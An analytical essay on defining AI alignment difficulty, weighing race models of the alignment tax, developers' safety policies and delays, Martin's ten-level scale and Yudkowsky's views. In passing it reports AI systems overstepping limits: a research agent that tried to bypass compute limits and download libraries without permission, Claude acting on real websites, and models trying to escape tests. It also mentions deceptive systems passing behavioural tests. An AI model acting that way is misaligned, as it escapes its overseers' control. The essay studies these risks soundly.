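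If the follower concedes, it gets s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a rival's safe AI is worth to the follower. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by reducing its own safety to just below s − D/k. Its payoff is then just below s − D/k as well, because it gets 1 if its AI is safe and 0 if not. The follower concedes as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D/k, which means s ≤ D/(ke).

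The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the follower, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/(ke)).

If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and one unit of safety offsets one unit of lead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it concedes (0.4 × 0.5) or undercuts the leader's safety level (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to undercut.

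A more conscientious leader would not make this race safer. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.3 from conceding and almost 0.4 from undercutting, so it would undercut and win with a safety level just under 0.4. The risk would be slightly above 60 percent, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to just under 0.2. Yet both teams would gain if something bound them both to full safety, because the leader would expect 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2.

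Better methods or better relations would also help:

| Price of safety (k) | Enmity (e) | Safety chosen | Risk of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers might halve k by finding an alignment method with a lower tax, and diplomats might halve e by negotiating a joint project. Either change alone reduces the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent, and both together reduce it to zero. Whichever comes first therefore removes 40 points, and the second removes 20. Because the formula contains only the product of k and e, there is no unique way to say how much of the original risk was technical and how much came from rivalry. The risk would disappear if the alignment tax were zero, however bitter the rivalry, or if neither team minded losing, however high the tax.

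The same formula applies to a nine-month delay if capability is measured in months of progress, so that k is 9. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader would choose full safety once its lead reaches four and a half months, because a follower that far behind could win only by accepting at least an even chance of disaster. With a lead of two months, the bottom of the range in Greenblatt's plan, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.44, and the risk of disaster would be 56 percent.

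The original model already included the alignment tax in another form. Dividing every score by k doesn't change who wins, so a race with an alignment tax of k is equivalent to the original race with a maximum capability of μ/k. Lowering the tax therefore has the same effect as making skill matter more. Armstrong and colleagues thought the importance of skill depended largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks, which is close to proposing a lower alignment tax.

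The extension leaves out much of what makes alignment difficult. It assumes that full safety is achievable with enough sacrifice and that both teams know how much risk remains at each level of safety. Real developers know neither. The leader's choice depends only on the product of k and e because the extension also assumes that each additional point of safety requires the same sacrifice. If the last few points required much more than the first, the choice would still depend on both k and e, but not only on their product.

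Sixty percent is also the best case with these numbers. If the teams chose at the same time, some riskier outcomes would be stable too. In one of them, the follower takes no precautions, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and neither team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### When safer technology does not reduce the risk

Cheaper safety never makes the race more dangerous in this extension, because the teams have no option to wait. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyse a race in which they do. Two states compete to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon, and their knowledge of it grows over time. In each period, a state can do one of three things:

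- It can wait until it understands the technology better.
- It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build.
- It can deploy a less capable version that it understands better, if it knows enough to have one.

A more capable version of the technology gives a state a better chance of winning the race but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

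Making the most capable version safer reduces the danger of each use, but it also gives states that were holding back a reason to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect risk compensation, and in some cases it outweighs the direct benefit.

In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low at 0.3 and one state is slightly ahead. If each use of the most capable version has a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, both states wait, and if the second state catches up, they deploy only the less capable version, which has a 5 percent risk. If the risk per use of the most capable version is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most capable version they have at every stage.

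With these parameters, an improvement in the technology that lowers the risk per use from 22 percent to 16 percent raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further improvements bring the overall chance down again, but it is still about 5 percent when the risk per use is 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows.

The effect of a safety improvement depends on how hostile the states are. Hostile rivals are more likely to be deploying their most powerful systems already, so making those systems safer usually helps. Rivals on better terms are more likely to be holding back, and safety improvements could lead them to deploy more powerful systems. Lower enmity still never increases the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they add up to a large improvement,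 or concentrate on making a less powerful version safer so that states use it instead of the more powerful one.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI companies. A state that holds back a weapon may not lose much by waiting, but a company that waits gives up revenue, so it may behave more like one of the hostile states and deploy anyway. Even so, the example is awkward for anyone who measures alignment difficulty by the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe becomes more likely after the engineers make the technical problem easier.

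In this model too, a longer lead can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the enmity between the states and how far behind the trailing state is. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows, it may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

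### How developers' policies treat rivals

Two leading developers take their rivals' conduct into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its plan for handling AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI updated the plan in April 2025, it said that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

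Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements part of the way toward a careless rival's, much as each team in the race model adjusts its safety in response to the others'. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to satisfy as rivals behave worse, because one more poorly protected system adds less to a danger that already exists. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it only permits weaker safeguards and does not show that OpenAI has weakened any in response.

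Anthropic's policy has changed more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the older version specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Semafor described this as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

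The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives a fuller version of this argument. The danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

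| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
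| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation in the nine-month case and the one in which the race model predicts the least safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve.

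In the race model, teams are most careful when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. Ignorance about rivals also works differently for Anthropic, whose first two commitments apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information about them, so a competitor that reveals little can keep those commitments from applying.

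Critics took the change as proof that developers do not keep voluntary promises under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless. The new policy shows that Anthropic is unwilling to promise an unconditional pause, but not that competition has already forced the company to release something it considered unsafe. Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

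That may soon change, because "highly capable" in the policy refers to models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if, for example, AI doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it, but called that assessment uncertain. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Whether Anthropic has to delay a model under the first two commitments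 may soon depend mostly on what it knows about its rivals.

### What developers have paid

A company's delays are better evidence than its policies of what it will give up for safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about slowing AI development. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is Anthropic's own account, but the essay came with a specific example. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the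 teams that make its models more capable, and some of their new work focuses on alignment.

Two other delays affected models that already existed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough. The company also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

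These decisions count against the view that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. Semafor noted in its report on the February policy change that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months later, one of those companies slowed down alone, at least briefly.

The six-week delay is still less than a sixth of the alignment tax in the nine-month case, and Anthropic was moving fast when it chose to wait. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that rate, it could stop all progress for six weeks and still advance further in a year than it had in the previous one. Its willingness to wait six weeks is therefore weak evidence of what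 it would do if alignment required most of a year and a rival was a month behind.

The delay may not have cost Anthropic money on balance. Its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors, customers or recruits reward caution, those rewards offset some of what a developer loses by taking time for safety. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The rise in the share price is weaker evidence that caution is rewarded, because it reflects everything investors learned or guessed that day. It also doesn't measure how much of its technical lead Anthropic gave up.

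Amodei also limits how long he would wait. He thinks a complete halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This concern corresponds to enmity in the race model. The worse a rival's success seems to a developer, the more risk the developer will accept to prevent it, even if the alignment tax stays the same.

Some precautions put a developer at little disadvantage in the race. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It already had a milder measure in place, a classifier described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks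 a model's action when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, then ends the task and alerts a person.

The suspension probably made some tests less realistic and gave engineers extra work. But customers don't buy evaluations, so a rival that kept its own tests online would not have taken business from Anthropic. The company had other reasons to act, since further incidents could have damaged its reputation or led to lawsuits. The suspension is good evidence that a developer will accept some inconvenience after something goes wrong, but we can learn little from it about competitive pressure, because Anthropic faced so little.

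### The cost of slowing down together

In the two-team example, both teams would be better off if something bound them to full safety. A developer could try to reach such an agreement with its rivals, but agreements among competitors carry a legal risk. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

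The lawsuit shows that even publicly supporting a slowdown can expose a company to legal costs. But an allegation doesn't establish that the companies had an agreement, or that a court would forbid one meant to improve safety. It also doesn't show that antitrust law, rather than the wish to win, keeps developers from slowing down together. Companies that don't want to slow down could use the law as an excuse. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

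Legislation could bind every developer without an agreement among them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, although a company gives up less by supporting a common rule than by delaying its own model. Amodei has proposed two ways for a government to slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until their developers have suitable safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. A company that found a cheaper way to meet the standard could resume sooner, so a rule meant to restrain the race would also encourage companies to reduce the alignment tax.

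## The technical definition: difficulty as a property of the problem

Under the technical definition, a race between developers doesn't make alignment harder. Difficulty depends on what AI systems are like and which methods would align them, so it would be the same if only one developer existed. Sammy Martin has worked out a version of this view in detail, using a ten-level scale that divides Olah's range of projects more finely. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society.

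| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no special effort to align the system |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which AI models supply much of the feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which lets people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings |
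| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out beforehand, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

From level 4 upwards, Martin assumes that a capable system with perfect ratings from people has probably learned to produce what they will approve of, rather than to pursue the goal they intended. From level 8 upwards, he assumes that systems' capabilities increase so much and so suddenly that earlier methods stop working.

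The levels in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* are in order, but Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. He ranks a technique higher if it should solve every problem that lower-ranked techniques solve, and others. He doesn't know how hard each technique will be to develop, and he allows that inspecting a model's internal workings could prove much easier than scalable oversight, which ranks lower.

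In a footnote, Martin considers an objection to calling the lower levels easy. Even if human feedback produces systems that never deceive anyone, economic competition might push companies to train them towards crude goals that are easy to measure, and this could still be very difficult to deal with. He replies that his scale measures technical alignment, "not how difficult AI existential safety is overall".

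### Alignment and deployment

Martin separates these two kinds of difficulty more fully in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024). The alignment problem is to align powerful AI systems so that we can be confident they can reduce the risks from misused or unaligned ones. The deployment problem is whether people then use them effectively for that purpose. Safety requires solving both problems.

Martin also considers developers who knowingly hand decisions to systems with crude goals because of commercial pressure or a race. He writes that this "is not an alignment failure". It could happen at any level of the scale, but it matters most at the easier levels, where deceptive systems are less likely to cause catastrophes.

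Martin contrasts this with a mistake in specifying a goal. An AI system designed to do research on its own tried to bypass limits on its computing power and to download software libraries without permission. Martin blames an oversimplified objective, which rewarded completed research but included no limits on resources. He counts this as an alignment failure at levels 1 to 3, because the developers had not intended the behaviour.

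The line between the two depends on what developers know and want. Suppose two companies train identical systems to maximize the hours people spend on a website. The first believes that more hours mean more satisfied users. The second knows they don't, but expects to lose advertisers to a rival if it maximizes anything else. On Martin's account, only the first company, which made an honest mistake, has an alignment failure, and nobody could tell which company that was by examining the systems. This is odd for a property of a technical problem, but it follows from defining alignment by what developers intend.

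In the nine-month case, the two holdouts did not want systems they couldn't control, so their systems were misaligned in any ordinary sense. But that doesn't show that alignment was hard, just as a collapsed bridge doesn't show that nobody knew how to build bridges. Martin lists unusually reckless developers and institutional mistakes among the main dangers when alignment is technically easy, and the two holdouts fit that description.

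### The argument for leaving out costs and races

One can reconstruct the case for the technical definition as two premises and a conclusion:

- Whether a method works does not depend on who uses it.
- People should keep questions apart if they call for different evidence and different remedies.
- Therefore the cost of a method, and the race that tempts developers to skip it, belong outside alignment difficulty.

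Martin's description of level 2 somewhat complicates the claim that a method works regardless of who uses it, because it says human feedback is enough "when done diligently". A hurried developer might collect ratings for common situations but neglect unusual ones, and so fail where a careful developer would succeed. The two developers have not really used the same method, though. If a method's description includes the range of situations and the quality of the ratings, anyone who follows it should get the same result. The claim is true of methods described this fully, but less reliable for a short name such as "human feedback", which covers both the careful procedure and the hurried one.

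Whether a method works also depends on the kind of system. Martin suggests that Constitutional AI might be enough for an ordinary language model but fail for an equally capable agent trained by reinforcement learning. An agent built from several connected language models might be easier to align than one large model trained as a unit, because people can follow more of the agent's reasoning. If the single model performed better, competition would push developers towards the design that is harder to align.

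One could answer that these are different alignment problems, each with its own difficulty. Martin points out that once we specify the architecture, the tasks and the training, whether the system will behave as desired is "a matter of logical necessity". The premise holds for a problem specified this fully, but people who ask how hard alignment will be rarely have such a specification in mind. They usually want to know about the systems companies will build, and companies choose their designs partly in response to one another.

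*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, separates risks according to the measures that would reduce them. Misuse occurs when a user sets out to cause harm, misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, and mistakes when a system causes harm without realizing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, where changing only one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

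The plan leaves structural risks aside, mainly because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer would struggle to provide. This division of labour is reasonable because engineers can test an oversight method on a model, whereas evidence about an AI race comes from how companies and governments behave. Shah and colleagues still call technical work only half of the picture and warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

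They also acknowledge that their areas overlap, and the nine-month case can fall into two of them. Suppose that either holdout's system would have caused the catastrophe by itself. Aligning just one of them would not have prevented it, so the case meets the definitions of both misalignment and structural risk. If only one developer had skipped the method, aligning its system would have prevented the catastrophe, and the case would no longer be structural. Yet the competitive pressure could be just as strong, and the same remedies would help, such as a shorter delay or a rule that binds everyone. Sorting by cause therefore classifies these two cases differently even though they need the same response.

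*Alignment is not all you need*, a post by a writer at BlueDot Impact, an AI safety organization, similarly separates alignment from coordination and several other challenges, which it argues "exist independently of the alignment problem". In the comments, the writer defends a narrow meaning of alignment because it makes the challenges easier to divide into smaller problems. One reader doubts that coordination is much of a separate problem. The reader argues that a company that spent heavily on finding a solution would have every reason to use it, because failing to use it would leave the company in as much danger as not having one.

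The reader is right about a developer with no rivals, but not about the two-team race. In that race, the leader accepts a 60 percent risk of disaster because a safer choice would let the follower win. Coordination is therefore a separate problem from alignment, but its size depends on alignment, because the two teams would not need an agreement if they had a method with no alignment tax.

Even if both premises are true, they don't establish what "difficulty" should mean. We can study two questions separately and still count both as parts of one difficulty, just as an engineer can with a bridge's foundations and deck. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano has no strong view about whether "alignment" should name the narrow problem, but thinks some term should. The argument supports having such a term, but doesn't show that people who use "alignment difficulty" more broadly are mistaken.

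The conclusion is also too broad about costs, because the premises give no reason to exclude the labour of applying a method.

### How rivals affect what counts as "well enough"

A more serious problem comes from Martin's standard of success. In 2023 he defined alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide an AI system "well enough to effectively mitigate the risks" from unaligned, potentially dangerous systems. How well the system must be guided depends on how great those risks are, which depends partly on what other developers do.

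Martin's 2024 article clarifies this connection with what he calls high impact tasks, which would greatly reduce the overall risk from AI. Examples include quickly and cheaply securing computer systems against any attacker, predicting the long-term consequences of political decisions better than any person could, and safely producing self-replicating nanotechnology. An aligned AI has to be able to do enough of these tasks and want to do them as its developers intend.

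The tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and Martin thinks people's views about them depend on how much they fear other developers' systems. Someone who expects alignment to be hard will expect other developers to produce more unaligned systems, and so will want an aligned AI to perform more powerful tasks. Those tasks require more capable systems, which are probably harder to align. Competition therefore affects difficulty by changing what counts as success, even though Martin classifies races under a different problem.

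We can see the size of this effect by applying a formula to one such task. Stephen McAleese (2023), in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, considers an AI system that does alignment research. If the system can do a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p).

Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that aligning superintelligence would take human researchers another 100 years. If a rival will release a dangerous system in T years, the research has to go 100/T times as fast, so the fraction to automate is

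p = 1 − T/100.

| Time until the rival's release | Speed-up needed | Work to automate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2 times | 50 |
| 10 years | 10 times | 90 |
| 1 year | 100 times | 99 |
| 9 months | 133 times | 99.25 |

The amount of automation affects how well people can check the results. In one of McAleese's examples, a paper takes 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate. If the AI system writes the papers and people only evaluate them, research can be up to 100 times as fast. That is just enough if the rival is a year away. If the rival is nine months away, people would have only 45 minutes for each paper and would have to check less thoroughly or leave some papers unread.

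At the time, Leike hoped for thousands of years of research every week. Even 1,000 years a week would mean working 52,000 times as fast, leaving about seven seconds for each paper. People would have to trust the system's work almost without checking it, and methods that rely on human judgement of its output would no longer be enough. McAleese thinks the difficulty of aligning an automated researcher depends on how much people want it to accelerate research. The rival's schedule can therefore move the same project up Martin's scale, even though nothing about how AI systems learn has changed.

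A reader of the 2024 article objected that the difficulty of high impact tasks probably depends more on the balance between attack and defence than on alignment. Martin agreed that this balance was important, perhaps the most important factor, and added others, such as how quickly dangerous technology spreads, whether there are hostile countries, and whether governments or companies develop AI. Because the article was about alignment, he wrote, "I'm pretending that everything else is held fixed". This is a legitimate way to isolate one factor, but the meaning of a level on the scale is clear only if we know what he assumes about the others.

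Martin's standard also complicates the nine-month case. Before the catastrophe, four developers had a method that would align their own systems, so the method worked on a simple technical definition. But Martin requires confidence that aligned systems will be able to reduce the risk from unaligned ones, and if the four developers' systems arrived nine months after the holdouts' systems, they came too late to do that. It is therefore unclear whether the four had solved the alignment problem by his standard. The same method might have met it if one of the four had been far enough ahead to release its system first.

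### Fixing the task in advance

Martin also considers reading "well enough" as requiring a method that works at every level of capability. This makes difficulty independent of competition, because such a method would align whichever system the situation calls for. But it could make alignment look much harder than it needs to be. Martin reports that Leike and his colleagues knew of no method that would work indefinitely, but expected to need only one good enough to align a system that could automate alignment research. If they are right, a world could count as hard by this standard even if developers already had every method they would ever need.

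A less demanding approach is to choose a particular task in advance. For example, we could ask how hard it is to align an AI that makes alignment research 100 times as fast. The answer would be the same whether the nearest rival was nine months or ten years away, so difficulty would again be a property of the technical problem. DeepMind's plan similarly specifies a level of capability. It covers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work.

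Under the technical definition, a system can be easy to align without making us safe. A system that makes research 100 times as fast would be more than enough if the rival were ten years away, but not quite enough if the rival were nine months away. To judge how much danger it faced, a government would therefore need to know both how easy the system was to align and whether the task was sufficient, which depends on what rivals are doing. Martin's standard combines these two questions, which makes it more useful, but it no longer describes the technical problem alone.

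Choosing the task can also be difficult. In reply to another reader, Martin imagines using level 4 techniques to align a system that automates the inspection of other models, which is itself a level 6 technique. Researchers then use that technique to align a second system, which can strengthen cyber defence and find unaligned AI on the internet. He puts the whole project at level 4, because people need to align only the first system themselves. Someone who had fixed cyber defence as the task and overlooked the intermediate step would have put it at level 6. But the easier route takes several stages, and a developer in a close race may not have time for them.

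McAleese's post suggests considering both the capability that a task requires and the difficulty of aligning a system that can do it, and charts them on separate axes. A reply in the comments describes difficulty as the slope of a line on such a chart. The line is nearly flat in an easy world, where alignment gets only slightly harder as systems become more capable, and steep in a hard one. Rivals may determine how far along the line developers have to go, but they don't change its slope.

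Martin at first said this was better than his own approach, because many people combined the two questions in "a fairly unprincipled way". By 2024 he argued instead for a single scale, because people who expect alignment to require complex feedback also tend to think the necessary tasks are very difficult.

Martin's earlier view seems better. Even if the two beliefs usually go together, readers can't tell from a single number when they don't. One forecaster might choose level 6 because they think AI systems are deceptive even when doing modest tasks. Another might choose it because they think systems are fairly easy to align, but that a hostile rival makes extremely powerful ones necessary. The first has more reason to fund research on deception, and the second has a reason to support negotiations with the rival. One reason to adopt the technical definition was to keep questions with different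 remedies separate.

### Methods at any price

Under the technical definition, a method can also count as a solution even if nobody could afford it. Martin's version counts a method as a failure if it leaves an AI unable to perform high-impact tasks, but it sets no limit on money, labour or time. His 2023 definition includes effort, so a very laborious method should at least count as difficult. His levels, however, rank techniques rather than the amount of work they take.

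Suppose human feedback is enough to align transformative AI, but only with a trillion ratings, each taking a minute. At 2,000 working hours a year, the ratings would require about 8.3 million person-years of work, more than twice the estimate for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. This world would still be at level 2 on Martin's scale, one step above the easiest.

Martin expects the same amount of progress to take much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, and verification to become more expensive as the level rises. At low levels, good scores on truthfulness tests and high refusal rates for dangerous requests are enough evidence. At high levels, even long, realistic simulations combined with inspecting the model's internal workings could give false confidence. He thinks thorough work could become too expensive for most institutions.

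A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost, however, because AI can do some of the work. One reader pointed out that Constitutional AI is more complex than ordinary human feedback but may not be much harder to use, since AI models provide much of the feedback. Martin replied that his cost estimates assumed no substantial help from AI, which he acknowledged was unrealistic.

An obvious remedy is to count a method as a solution only if its alignment tax is below some limit. Shah and colleagues already consider whether developers could use a method in practice. They note that removing dangerous abilities from a model to prevent misuse might damage its useful abilities too much. Because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they also concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to existing training.

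Any such limit needs a figure, because the method in the nine-month case counts as a solution if the limit is a year's delay but not if it is six months. If the limit were based on what developers would tolerate, technical difficulty would depend on how close their rivals are. A limit chosen in advance would avoid this, but a method that met it might still cause too long a delay for a developer whose nearest rival was only a month behind.

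## The sociotechnical definition: difficulty as everything between us and a safe outcome

A definition that leaves out competition between developers can make alignment look easy even when no developer has time to do it. Yudkowsky counts the shortage of time as part of the problem. In a 2022 essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he calls alignment difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have", though he doesn't think it is impossible in principle. He thinks that if researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

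Without the textbook, researchers have to find those ideas before somebody else builds a dangerous system. They also have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, because a failure with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. He would accept a system that performs one hugely important task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived.

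### How rivals raise the bar

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't escape the problem by deciding not to build dangerous systems, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to as well. If all the leading developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline for solving the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

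A careful developer can't settle for a weak system either. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. The careful developer therefore needs a system that can do something drastic enough to stop every other developer from doing that. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but it shows roughly how powerful he thinks the system would have to be. He believes no system weak enough to be harmless could perform such an act.

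A developer with no rivals could use weak systems for decades and would never need a pivotal act. If it eventually built a dangerous system, though, it would still have to succeed on the first critical try, and Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to that requirement. Rivals determine when the critical try happens and how powerful the system must be, but they don't create the requirement.

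Yudkowsky also keeps a narrower category for the technical problem. In a separate section on "technical difficulties of alignment proper", he explains why training in safe conditions might not carry over to dangerous ones, and why a deceptive system could pass every test of its behaviour. Those difficulties would exist even if there were only one developer.

By his broader standard, the four careful developers in the nine-month case had a solution only if one of them could have used its system to stop the two holdouts in time. Martin's standard is similar, but he treats using aligned systems as a separate deployment problem. The essay also explains why a careful project might not get the extra years it would need under Yudkowsky's 2017 proposition.

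How much difficulty rivals add depends on how AI is expected to progress. One reader of the essay replied that many researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with smaller disasters along the way and no project far ahead. Developers would then not need a single decisive act, because they could catch failures early and spread good methods as they went. Fairly weak aligned systems could help with that, so a safe outcome would be easier to reach even with the same number of rivals.

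### Safety as a property of a whole system

Researchers who study industrial accidents also hold that a safe model is not enough, but for different reasons. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces their approach to Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. On this view, design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people who use the system and the institutions around it.

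*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing to show why safety depends on more than the model. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline with a link to click. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. To refuse every phishing request, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners.

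*AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that game their training. The argument therefore gives little support to a claim about systems that seek power. Whether a system is trying to deceive its developers is a fact about that system, even if the damage it can do depends on its surroundings. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

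Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply lessons from past disasters to AI. One case resembles the nine-month case. The US Navy had a programme for assuring the quality of submarine hulls and knew how to do the safety-critical work in an overhaul. Under pressure from its Cold War rival, it cut such work from the overhaul of the USS *Scorpion* to return the submarine to service sooner. The *Scorpion* was later lost. Kroll and colleagues see the same kind of permanent rush in talk of an "AI race" and in rapid product cycles. Because they chose cases that ended in disaster, their evidence shows how haste can cause accidents but not how often it does.

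They also describe accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. An accident can result from how several components, operators and managers interact, so they don't regard a good score on an alignment test, which describes only one component, as proof of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that audits of whole systems and organizations, which could check for such interactions, are not common.

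Both views count haste as a danger, but they disagree about what it endangers and what would help. Yudkowsky thinks his textbook would remove most of the difficulty, because he has in mind a technical problem that competition leaves too little time to solve. For Kroll and colleagues, the textbook would improve some components, but organizations would still have to keep the whole system safe through maintenance that never ends. They also reject the framing of risk as something that comes "from AI" or from hypothetical future inventions, and cite an earlier work of Yudkowsky's as an example of treating AI as too novel for ordinary safety concepts.

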